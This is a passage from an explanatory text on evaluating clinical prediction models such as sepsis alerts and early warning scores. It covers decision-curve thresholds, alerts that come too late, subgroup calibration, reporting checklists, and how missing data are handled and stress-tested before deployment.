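That range came from discussions with clinicians in several countries. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor, and at 40%, only three for every two. Asking for a ratio like this is easier than asking for a probability. A ward doctor could say how many patients they would be willing to assess urgently to find one who is deteriorating, and if the answer is 10, the threshold is 10%. The answer will depend on what staff do after an alert. A second set of vital signs is easy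 to take and justifies a low threshold, while moving someone to intensive care needs a much higher one. So the committee has to decide how staff will respond to an alert before it can evaluate the model.

If the response to a prediction is to prescribe a drug with known effects, the risk threshold for treatment can be calculated from those effects. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. At a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

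Analysts often pick the threshold from the data, choosing the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. The Van Calster guidance rejects this method because it assumes that the two matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. Vickers and colleagues warn against the related mistake of adopting the threshold where a model's curve looks best. Analysts have to choose the range of thresholds before they look at the curve.

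Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic sepsis model had a net benefit only at low thresholds, which apply when false alerts do little harm. The model could suit a hospital where an alert prompts a quick check by a nurse, but it is a poor basis for giving antibiotics automatically.

### Objections to decision curves

Critics point out that nobody can measure the benefit and harm in the formula. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, an article on breast radiotherapy, makes this point while using the method. Vickers, who introduced decision curves with Elena Elkin in 2006, and his colleagues reply that a model is useless for decisions without a threshold, because if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, there is no decision to evaluate. I find little to fault in that reply, but people can agree on the wrong threshold. A committee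 that underestimates the harm of needless antibiotics, for example, will get a curve that overstates the model's benefit.

Other critics object that decision curves usually come without confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues answer that someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The analogy works when switching takes no effort. But a hospital that turns on an alert has to train people and change routines, so it has good reason to ask whether a small advantage would persist in another year of data. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed, and Van Calster and colleagues say the use of intervals has been debated recently.

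The formula also leaves out the effort of running the model. An analyst can subtract a penalty for that effort or judge whether the gain is worth it. At the invented hospital, the software has to score about 51 patients for each net true positive (1/0.0194). That takes little effort if the scoring is automatic, but a lot if each score needs an extra blood test.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation gives every true alert the same value and assumes that staff act on all of them. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that the method simplifies and suggest a fuller decision analysis when the result is close. For a ward alert, the assumption of equal value is most likely to fail, because some correct alerts come too late to be useful.

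### Correct predictions that come too late

Kamran and colleagues tested this directly on the first Epic sepsis model, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They treated an order for any of four things as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Then they discarded every prediction made after the first such order. The AUROC fell below chance, as described earlier, and the results at the hospital's own alert threshold were just as bad:

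| Predictions counted | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so by the last row a nurse picking patients at random would have done about as well.

The likely explanation is that the model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score and triggers an alert. If the patient has sepsis, the alert counts as a true positive in the net benefit formula, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from it.

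Some of the drop occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that left out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the check on the second version and concluded that its performance did not drop significantly. But under the sepsis definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. It did not fall when they kept only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic, but that definition already dates sepsis from a culture or antibiotic, so the cutoff could hardly have removed much. A measure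 that reflects how many alerts are correct improved when only predictions before the lactate order were counted, and the AUROC of 0.75 is far better than the first version's. The second version probably gives some real warning, though less than its headline figure suggests.

How much warning a model must give depends on when doctors would act without it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. A model that correctly predicted sepsis four hours before that point would still alert doctors three hours after the average recommended start.

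*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that some studies test predictions at a fixed number of hours before sepsis onset instead of using each patient's highest score. A committee comparing two vendors' figures should check that both used the same approach.

At the invented hospital, the 950 false alerts offset the benefit of about 106 true ones (950/9). If staff had already responded to 195 of the 300 correctly flagged patients before the alert appeared, only 105 useful alerts would remain, and the net benefit would be slightly below zero. An analyst can use the times of orders and emergency calls in the record to estimate how many patients staff had responded to before the alert.

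### Comparison with simpler scores

Most hospitals already have some way of spotting patients who are getting worse, so a new model should perform better than that method. A common one is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by Britain's Royal College of Physicians. A nurse can calculate it without a computer by adding up points for vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature.

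The largest comparison covers about two million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* compares how well NEWS and a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results, demographics and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. The researchers weighted the data to reduce the distortion from treatment given after a prediction. The machine-learning model ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.932 against 0.902 for NEWS. But its largest advantage in net benefit, at any threshold they examined, was 1.8 extra correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

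For a hospital the size of the hypothetical one, that is about two patients a year. Few patients die within any given 24 hours, and net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have the event, so even a perfect model could have increased it only by a limited amount. Still, the comparison shows how small the practical benefit of a 0.03 gain in AUROC can be.

The advantage also differs greatly between low-risk and high-risk patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, where the overall advantage was 1.9 per 10,000. It was 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 4 or less and 78.1 among those with a score of 7 or more. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for high-risk patients. That is a reasonable idea to test, but a NEWS of 7 should already prompt an urgent review, so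 a doctor may be about to see some of the extra patients identified.

The Danish researchers also tested a simpler version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature. In the preprint, this reduced correct identifications by at most 1.7 per 10,000 patients, and they estimated that it would save about three minutes of staff time per patient encounter. In the high-risk group, though, Yesil reports a reduction of 60.2 per 10,000, so a hospital could not safely drop those measurements for everyone.

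Complex models don't always outperform simpler ones, even at ranking patients by risk. Inside Precision Medicine reports that in a study led by Dana Edelson at the University of Chicago, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) predicted deterioration significantly better than two of the AI-based systems.

The comparison should also include staff judgment. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* compared clinicians' own estimates with several early warning scores. The clinicians' estimates had about the same net benefit as the best score and a higher net benefit than two others across most thresholds. A hospital can collect such estimates for a few weeks by asking nurses to record how worried they are about each patient.

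Beating NEWS is also a modest achievement. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that reviews and randomized trials have not found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. It argues that a score must add to what is already evident at the bedside, and that staff must be able to act on it.

### Checking groups of patients separately

A model can be well calibrated overall and still misstate the risk of nearly every patient. For example, a hospital's model might display a risk of 10% for a group of patients. Half are over 80 and have a true risk of 14%, while the younger half have a true risk of 6%. The average is 10%, so the group's point lies on the diagonal of the calibration plot. But the model underestimates the older patients' risk, and staff who act on it would attend to younger patients who don't need them.

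*The impact of age on prediction performance of National Early Warning Score* (Nissen, Candel and colleagues, 2022) found that NEWS underestimated risk in patients over 80 arriving at Danish and Dutch emergency departments unless the calculation included age. Checking for this kind of error requires a separate calibration plot for each important group, including groups defined by characteristics the model doesn't use. No model will be right for every possible combination of characteristics, so the committee should choose the groups in advance.

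It also matters whether a model ranks patients less well in some groups than in others, and the clinical setting can matter more than demographics. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters, but 68% of those were people who went home from the emergency department, and healthy people with minor complaints are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a ward. The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, so the model did not rank Black patients less well, but an AUROC can't show whether the predicted risks were equally accurate for both groups.

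Small groups are hard to assess. If a tenth of the 500 patients who deteriorate each year at the invented hospital belong to one ethnic group, a year of data provides 50 events, well short of the 100 to 200 recommended in the early advice. The hospital could combine several years of data or pool its data with nearby hospitals.

Even good calibration in every group doesn't guarantee fair decisions. Clift gives the example of a group that has historically received worse care and therefore had worse outcomes. A model can predict those outcomes accurately. If doctors then withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, the group continues to do badly and the predictions look correct.

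### What a published evaluation should contain

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and recommended reporting the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event, which shows how much the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct alerts can accompany these but shouldn't replace them.

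They warn against 15 of the 32 measures, many of them common in machine learning. One reason is that a wrong model can score better than a correct one on some of them. When they recalibrated ADNEX so that its predicted risks matched patients' outcomes more closely, accuracy and the F1 score, a popular combination of sensitivity and positive predictive value, both got worse. A vendor who tuned a model to maximize either measure could therefore sell hospitals a version whose predicted risks match outcomes less closely.

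TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It asks researchers to state where the data came from, who was eligible, how they defined the outcome and predictors, how they chose the sample size and handled missing values, and how the model performed, including in key subgroups. It also covers fairness and the availability of the data, code and model. Dutta and colleagues followed it. Following the checklist makes a study easier for a committee to judge, but a fully reported study can still be badly designed.

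PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the design of prediction model studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Readers use the answers to rate the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the evaluation, and whether the study applies to their own patients and purpose. Epic's first sepsis model would have raised concerns under the outcome heading because of how its developers defined sepsis and determined when it began.

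Few models do well in such an assessment. Clift cites a review of more than 900 models for breast cancer outcomes, nearly all of which were at high risk of bias.

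## Choosing how the model handles missing data

A prediction formula normally needs a number for every input, and hospital records rarely contain them all. A researcher can spend weeks filling the gaps in a dataset or leave out patients with incomplete records, but software on a ward has to produce a risk for one patient within seconds, before anyone knows the outcome. The vendor of the invented hospital's model has already decided what the model does when a value is missing, and that decision partly determines which patients set off an alert.

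### Why values are missing

A value is often missing because nobody measured it. The doctor may have seen no reason for a test, or the patient may have been unable to provide the information, as when someone with a head injury can't say which drugs they take. In other cases staff took the measurement but it never reached the record, for example because a device failed to transmit it, as Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *missForestPredict*. A result may also be missing because the laboratory is still working on the sample.

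A blank can also mean "no". According to *Routine clinical care data from thirteen cardiac outpatient clinics*, which describes a Dutch database, researchers can assume that patients without an entry in the medication file take no medication. That assumption would not work for a blank lactate result, because everyone has some lactate in their blood.

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin:

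- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. A porter drops a tray of blood samples.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on information that is in the record. Suppose nurses always send a lactate sample when the recorded blood pressure is low, and otherwise pick one patient in five by lot. Patients without a result are healthier on average, but among patients with the same blood pressure, those with and without a result have similar lactate levels.
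- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the missing value itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. A doctor sees a patient chatting comfortably and skips the test. Patients without a result then have lower lactate levels than their records would suggest.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the gaps in the blood pressure example follow a rule. An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because telling them apart would require the missing values. The analyst has to ask the staff why they order the test.

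### When a missing test is itself a clue

Many gaps in hospital records are probably not random, because doctors order tests for reasons they don't write down. At the Dutch clinics, cardiologists measured high-sensitivity troponin, a marker of heart damage, only if they suspected a serious heart problem. A missing troponin result suggests the cardiologist wasn't very worried, which is useful information about the patient.

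A missing value can also indicate a higher risk. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from the use of blood thinners. Patients who can't report their medication are more likely to have the injury. In the paper's data on 678 patients who came to a Bordeaux trauma center after high-speed accidents, information on low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the rest. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look well, but that alone would have left more values missing among the less severely injured. Before assuming that a missing test is reassuring, a hospital should check in its own records whether patients without the test were at higher or lower risk.

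The paper's main contribution is to separate two probabilities that a model could estimate:

missingness-unconditional: Pr(*Y* | *X*ₒ)

missingness-conditional: Pr(*Y* | *X*ₒ, *M*)

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X*ₒ is the set of available values, and *M* records which values are missing. The two probabilities are equal if knowing which values are missing doesn't help predict the outcome once the available values are known. Otherwise a model can estimate only one of them correctly.

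The conditional probability is easier to estimate than the unconditional one. A developer can take past patients with the same gaps and see how many had the event, regardless of why the values are missing. To estimate the unconditional probability, the developer needs to know how lactate relates to deterioration in patients whose lactate nobody measured, which no dataset contains. Developers usually solve this by assuming that the values are missing at random, although Catoire and colleagues prove that a somewhat weaker assumption is enough.

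The conditional probability also uses more information, so it should be more accurate as long as staff keep ordering tests for the same reasons. If those reasons change, the resulting missingness shift can cancel the gain.

Part of that accuracy may also be of little use to doctors. A model that lowers its risk score when a lactate result is missing relies partly on what doctors already suspect, as the first Epic sepsis model did. Such a model may give a low score because the doctor didn't order the test, and the doctor may then take that score as confirmation that the test was unnecessary.

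### What the software can do at the bedside

The simplest policy is to give no risk estimate until every value is available. This prevents anyone from acting on an invented number, but it leaves many patients without a prediction. In Bordeaux, more than a third of the patients lacked at least one of only four predictors. Staff can't always supply the missing value. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery that ran while patients were under anesthesia, when the anesthetist could no longer ask them for information.

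Most alternatives use imputation, which fills in a missing value with an estimate. Software can use the average among patients who have the value, which requires storing only one number per input. The University Medical Center in Utrecht did this in a live heart-risk dashboard, according to *A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management*. The method is quick, but Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, point out that it works only for the average individual. If the patient has had the test before, the latest result is often a better guess. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* filled gaps in its test data this way because clinicians often do the same.

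Software can also estimate the missing value from the patient's other values, which is called regression imputation or deterministic imputation. This requires a stored equation for each input that might be missing, and a way to handle several missing inputs at once. Albu and colleagues' program starts with averages and improves them over several rounds, using stored sets of decision trees. It works for a single new patient and does not need the outcome.

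The accuracy of such estimates depends on how strongly the inputs are related. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, all the other available information explained just 11% of the variation in systolic blood pressure. An estimate would have been uncertain by about 37 mmHg in either direction, so a patient with an estimated pressure of 120 could plausibly have had a true pressure of 83 or 157. The researchers left out the 761 patients without a reading.

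Multiple imputation shows the uncertainty about a missing value. The software draws several plausible values at random, calculates a risk with each and averages the results. During development, the analyst must include the outcome when drawing the values, because draws that ignore it would weaken the apparent link between lactate and deterioration. An analyst who instead fills in a single best estimate must leave the outcome out. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a mathematical proof of both rules.

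This makes multiple imputation awkward at the bedside, where nobody knows the outcome yet. Mi and colleagues describe the standard approach, which is to add the new patient to the development data and rerun the whole procedure. The hospital would need secure access to thousands of other patients' records and enough computing power to do this quickly. Researchers have found shortcuts. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospitalized COVID-19 patients, proposes storing the imputation models and showing clinicians a range of risks as well as the average. Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024), in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, used a method that stores only the average of each input and how the inputs vary together.

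Some clinics lack certain inputs for all their patients, for instance because they don't take blood. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* tested imputation for this case with data from 359 women in Bern. It recommends using the resulting risk estimates as a first indication, not as a replacement for the full calculation.

A missing indicator is an extra yes-or-no input that records whether a value is absent. The software still fills in a number, but the formula then adjusts the predicted risk based on the outcomes of past patients who were missing the same value. Models built from decision trees can get a similar effect by treating "missing" as a separate value.

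Pattern submodels avoid imputation. The developer fits a separate formula for each combination of available inputs, using only patients with that combination, and the software applies the formula that matches the new patient. Ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations. Most never occur, but the rare ones have few patients from which to fit a formula. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume show that using the best formula for each combination gives the lowest average error across all patients. This doesn't hold for the AUROC, which compares patients across combinations.

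### One patient without a lactate result

Suppose the invented hospital's model used only two inputs, lactate in millimoles per liter and the number of breaths per minute:

*s* = −6.3 + 0.6 × lactate + 0.12 × breathing rate.

The software converts *s* into a risk with the logistic formula from the first section. A patient is breathing 24 times a minute and has no lactate result. Among patients with a result, the average lactate is 2.0, and the equation that best predicts lactate is 0.2 + 0.1 × breathing rate, which gives 2.6 for this patient. The developer has also fitted a submodel, *s* = −5.5 + 0.11 × breathing rate, to past patients without a lactate result.

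| Method | Calculation | Risk | Alert at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | −6.3 + 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.12 × 24 = −2.22 | 9.8% | No |
| Estimate from breathing rate | −6.3 + 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.12 × 24 = −1.86 | 13.5% | Yes |
| Pattern submodel | −5.5 + 0.11 × 24 = −2.86 | 5.4% | No |

The average lactate is too low a guess for someone breathing this fast. The submodel gives the lowest risk because doctors at this hospital tend to skip the test in patients who look well, and those patients seldom deteriorate. If multiple imputation drew lactate values of 1.6, 2.1, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.6, the risks would range from 7.9% to 22.1% and average 14.2%. A doctor who saw that range would know that the need for a review could depend on the missing result.

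The best answer depends on why the result is missing. If the laboratory's analyzer has broken down, the gap carries no information about the patient and 13.5% is the most reasonable estimate. If a doctor examined the patient and saw no need for the test, 5.4% is probably closer. If a worried doctor sent a sample 20 minutes ago, even 13.5% may be too low. The software can't distinguish these three cases unless it also checks for test orders, but doing so would make the score depend even more on what the doctor already suspects.

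### Does using the gaps improve predictions?

Catoire and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with two predictors, one of which had up to 70% of its values missing. Pattern submodels came close to the lowest possible error in all five scenarios. Multiple imputation without indicators did so only in the two scenarios where values were missing at random or completely at random.

The results from the Bordeaux patients are harder to interpret. Catoire and colleagues predicted severe injury, which 21.7% of the patients had, and measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for severe injury, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with missing indicators 0.299. The researchers interpret the pattern submodels' score as a sign that the pattern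 of missing data was itself informative.

Those scores are poor, though. A model that gave every patient a risk of 21.7% would score 0.170, so the submodels barely improved on it and both imputation methods did worse. Most of the submodels' advantage came from the 424 patients with complete data, for whom the software had nothing to fill in, so something other than the handling of gaps at the bedside must explain much of the difference. The researchers suspect that the model with indicators was too simple, because it didn't let the effect of one input depend on whether another was missing. In each of the five rarest patterns, with 2 to 45 patients each, multiple imputation scored better than the submodels.

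A larger analysis is more encouraging for submodels. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume applied them to data from SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 patients at several centers, to predict how abnormal each patient's vital signs and laboratory results would be on the third day. Submodels generally did better than filling in missing values with zeros, averages or multiple imputation. A hospital with many patients and a few common patterns of missing data could reasonably prefer them.

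### Matching the method across development, testing and use

A model's developers, its evaluators and the live software may each handle missing data differently. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, examined which combinations of methods work together. They sought a development method that reduces the model's performance in use as little as possible, and a testing method that estimates that performance without bias.

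The researchers simulated patients with two predictors and an outcome that occurred in 20% of them. One predictor was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients, and the reasons it was missing could differ between the development and test data. In some scenarios, whether it was missing depended partly on the outcome. A developer can account for that because past patients' outcomes are known, but when the model is used the outcome isn't known yet, so the same values are missing not at random. The researchers ran each of the 600 scenarios 100 times, with 100,000 patients for development and another 100,000 for testing.

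If staff must enter every value before the software gives a risk, multiple imputation, with the outcome included, worked best in the study for filling gaps in the development and test data. Even this gave misleading results when whether a value was missing depended on the value itself. If the software accepts gaps, the developer and evaluator should both handle them as the live software does. For software that fills in averages, every other development method studied made the predicted risks less accurate.

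Part of this conclusion follows from how Tsvetanova and colleagues defined bias. They compared each test with one that used the live software's method, so a test using that same method could not show any bias. The results for mismatched methods are more informative, because published studies often test a model with multiple imputation although the software will later fill in averages. This combination gave biased estimates of performance. The bias depended mainly on how the evaluator handled missing data, not on how the developer had.

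The invented hospital can act on that finding without the vendor's help. When it runs the model on last year's 10,000 admissions, it should leave the gaps in the records and let the software handle them as it would on the ward. An analyst who carefully fills them in first will measure the performance of a system the hospital won't use.

The researchers then studied 6,600 lung operations in Manchester and Liverpool, after which 204 patients (3.1%) died within 90 days. A measure of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood was missing for 1,208 patients, creatinine for 606 and body mass index for 569. Here, if the live software used regression imputation or multiple imputation, a test with either method gave about the right answer, even if the software used the other. Tests that filled in averages, used pattern submodels or left out patients with missing data were quite far off. The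 registry had already removed every variable with more than 20% of its values missing, which may have made the methods look more alike than they would on ordinary hospital records.

QRISK, a widely used calculator of future cardiovascular risk, handles missing data differently in use than it did in development, a mismatch that Tsvetanova and colleagues warn about. Its developers used multiple imputation with the outcome included, as if every future patient would have complete data, but the live calculator replaces missing values with averages or the most common category. The researchers' ideal is separate models for patients with complete and incomplete data, which developers rarely provide. For software that must accept missing values, the researchers recommend regression imputation or pattern submodels, because both can run without the original patients' data.

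### What clinicians accept

A method that works statistically can still fail if clinicians ignore scores based on estimated inputs. Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed clinicians in a network of 29 French trauma centers. Of 214 clinicians, 55 responded, and only 20 completed every question. The survey presented a patient with a missing value and three simple models that predicted hemorrhagic shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation caused by blood loss.

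Almost all of the 23 clinicians who answered the question said the average hemoglobin level did not help them decide. One wrote, "I don't see the relevance of giving him an average value." In their comments, many preferred to judge the missing value themselves from the rest of the patient's information. When a value is missing from a score they already use, some assume the worst plausible value, while others leave the score incomplete or use a different test. The clinicians chose multiple imputation, which the survey classed as a black-box method, in fewer than 10% of cases.

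The clinicians' answers were not entirely consistent. When Stempfle and colleagues asked them to rank methods, mean imputation was among the most popular for risk scores and decision trees, even though the same group had dismissed the average as useless for an individual patient. The survey had few complete responses, so it is better evidence of which objections a hospital will hear than of how common each one is. Several clinicians asked for imputed values to be clearly marked and shown with their uncertainty, which a vendor could easily do.

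In a study by Haitjema and colleagues, 17 clinicians in Utrecht used a heart-risk tool on three patient descriptions with missing values, and 13 completed all the questionnaires. The tool estimated each missing value from the patient's other values and showed a confidence interval for each estimate. Most clinicians found most of the estimates realistic, but fewer were comfortable with the predicted risk when the tool had filled in more values. When it had filled in only blood pressure and a marker of inflammation, 67% were comfortable, compared with 29% when it had filled in five values. The confidence intervals generally made clinicians less comfortable, and some included impossible negative numbers.

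Clinicians' comfort was also a poor guide to how well the method had worked. For the third patient, the tool estimated blood pressure, diabetes and the use of drugs against blood clots, showing the last two as probabilities. Fewer than one in five clinicians were comfortable with the resulting risk. After they saw the true values, 92% judged the difference in predicted risk acceptable, but only 54% said they were comfortable. For each of the three patients, at most 18% would have used the imputed results to choose a treatment. All three had a risk of about 15%, close to the usual treatment threshold, so a small error could have changed the decision.

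Both before and after seeing the estimates, 93% of the clinicians wanted to measure missing cholesterol, but only 13% to 35% wanted to measure the missing inflammation marker, which they said mattered little for treatment. Before launch, the invented hospital's nurses and doctors could likewise sort their model's inputs by how much they matter for treatment. For a minor input, the software could fill in an estimate and mark it as one. If lactate is missing and could move the patient across the 10% threshold, a prompt to take the sample would be more useful than a precise-looking risk.

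## Testing the model on incomplete and faulty data

The committee needs to know how much worse the software's predictions become when it fills gaps in a patient's record, even if the vendor has explained how it fills them. The invented hospital can find out in five steps, starting with an inventory of its data and ending with a trial run on live patients. The first four steps need only past records and a copy of the software that an analyst can run on altered data. None of the steps has an agreed pass mark, so the committee should write down its own limits before it sees the results.

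### Check which inputs exist when the model runs

For each input, an analyst works out how many patients had a value in the live record at the moment of prediction. This depends on when staff entered the value, which can be hours after they measured it. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at nine and enters it at noon, the database may file it under nine. A test on past records will then include that reading in a prediction made at ten, when the live record did not yet contain it. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes similar problems at the University of Michigan's hospital. The start and end dates of a drug can change as the treatment plan changes, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result.

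Sometimes the records don't contain an input the model needs. *Facing Dementia in Primary Care* (Yates, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Australian program that included an alert for patients at risk of dementia. The alert was based on an established risk score called CogDrisk, but general practice records lacked several of the score's variables. The designers used a reduced set, which lowered the specificity, and the tool marked 91,948 patients as eligible for a dementia assessment, far more than intended.

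Between January and September 2024, only 34 alerts appeared during consultations. The missing inputs are a better explanation for the oversized list than for the low number of alerts, since the tool was also incompatible with some doctors' software. Still, doctors doubted the accuracy of the alerts, and an inventory of the records would have shown which variables were missing before anyone built the tool.

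More often, an input is available, but for far fewer records than in the development data. Brusini, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying machine learning models in clinical settings*, studied a model that looks for adults whose doctors have recorded their type 1 diabetes as type 2. Its developers had trained it on national records from doctors' practices, and the researchers wanted to run it on records pooled by health care providers around Philadelphia. Body mass index was available for 96% to 98% of the national records but only 40% to 46% of the regional ones. Availability of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, fell from 39–47% to 11–13%, partly because fewer than half of the 50 institutions supplying most of the diagnoses shared their laboratory results.

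Before testing the model, the researchers removed the diagnosing doctor's specialty from its inputs because the regional data rarely contained it. The shared records arrived late, so they also changed the model from a tool for use during appointments to one for periodic screening. They then compared the national model with one retrained on the regional records. With the threshold set to catch 5% of the misclassified patients, 25.5% of the national model's flags were correct, compared with 35.4% of the retrained model's. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the true gain from retraining may be smaller.

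An inventory of inputs is necessary because software that fills gaps will produce a score even when an input is missing for every patient. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested a kidney disease model on 97 hospital patients whose data lacked seven of the model's 24 inputs. The study filled all seven with statistics from the training data, so those inputs carried no information about any individual patient.

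The hypothetical hospital's model passes this test if every input is available about as often as it was in the development data. If an input is never available, the hospital should ask the vendor for a version fitted without it. If an input is available less often than it was in the development data, the next test shows how much that matters.

### Delete values at rising rates

The analyst takes past patients who have a lactate result, deletes the result for 10% of them at random, and runs the software again. The analyst then repeats this at 20%, 30% and 50%, with several random draws at each rate. Since the software scores the same patients with and without the result, any change in their scores comes from the deletion.

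Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that all 10,000 of the invented hospital's patients had a lactate result. With the result deleted for 30% of them, sensitivity in that group falls from 60% to 40%:

| | Lactate available | Lactate deleted | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 210 | 60 | 270 |
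| Missed patients | 140 | 90 | 230 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 54% |

Overall sensitivity falls from 60% to 54%, and the model misses 30 more deteriorating patients a year. All 30 are in the group without a lactate result, where the model detects fewer than half of the patients who deteriorate. A committee that saw only the overall figure might accept the decline because it looks modest.

The analyst should therefore calculate every measure separately for patients without a lactate result. If a tenth of those who don't deteriorate still set off false alerts, net benefit in this group falls from 0.019 to 0.009, which is still better than having no alerts. The National Early Warning Score doesn't use lactate, so a missing result doesn't affect its performance. If it finds more than 40% of those who deteriorate, with no more false alerts, the software should display that score whenever lactate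 is missing. A separate calibration plot would show whether the model's risks are too low for the group as a whole. If they are, a correction for patients without lactate might recover some of the missed cases.

The analyst should delete together the values that would go missing together in practice. A lost blood sample removes several results at once, and a disconnected monitor removes hours of readings. Deleting one value at a time can underestimate the effect of these failures, because the related inputs that remain can partly make up for the missing one.

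Random deletion can also make a model look sturdier than it is. In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) examined non-medical datasets that are standard for testing graph neural networks. In some of them, about 99% of the entries were zeros, and performance dropped noticeably only after the researchers had deleted more than 90% of the entries. A hospital model with thousands of yes-or-no inputs, one for each drug a patient might have taken, could pass a random deletion test because most of its entries would also be zeros.

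The analyst should also check *which* patients the model flags, because the list can change while the AUROC stays the same. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used the records of 40,336 intensive care patients to train and test several versions of a sepsis model that differed only in how they filled in missing values. Each version flagged the 10% of test patients with the highest scores. In 22 of 28 pairwise comparisons, the AUROCs did not differ significantly, but the two lists shared only about 68% to 86% of their patients. A version that carried the last value forward had a higher AUROC than the others, and about four in ten of the patients it flagged were different from those the others flagged.

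Those figures probably overstate the clinical difference, because roughly seven in ten flagged patients did not have sepsis, and much of the change may have been one false alarm replacing another. The invented hospital cares most about how many deteriorating patients drop off the list after a deletion. Its committee might decide in advance that sensitivity must not fall by more than five percentage points in any affected group. The model would then fail the lactate test, and the hospital would need a fallback for the affected patients before launch.

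### Train under one pattern of gaps and test under another

Deleting values at random ignores the reasons staff order tests, and those reasons can change. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, introduced missingness shift, in which the patients are comparable but the process that causes gaps in their data changes. They proved that if the data don't show which values are missing, the best linear model for the old data can do arbitrarily worse on the new data than predicting the average for everyone, even when values disappear purely at random.

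Telling a model which values are missing doesn't keep its predictions reliable if the reasons for the gaps change, for example because doctors start ordering tests differently. The previous section's pattern submodel gave a patient without a lactate result a risk of only 5.4%, and that low figure depends on doctors skipping the test in people who look well. If the laboratory's analyzer breaks down, sick patients will lack the result too, and the submodel will give them the same low risks. Catoire and colleagues did not investigate how such submodels perform under this kind of change, called missingness shift.

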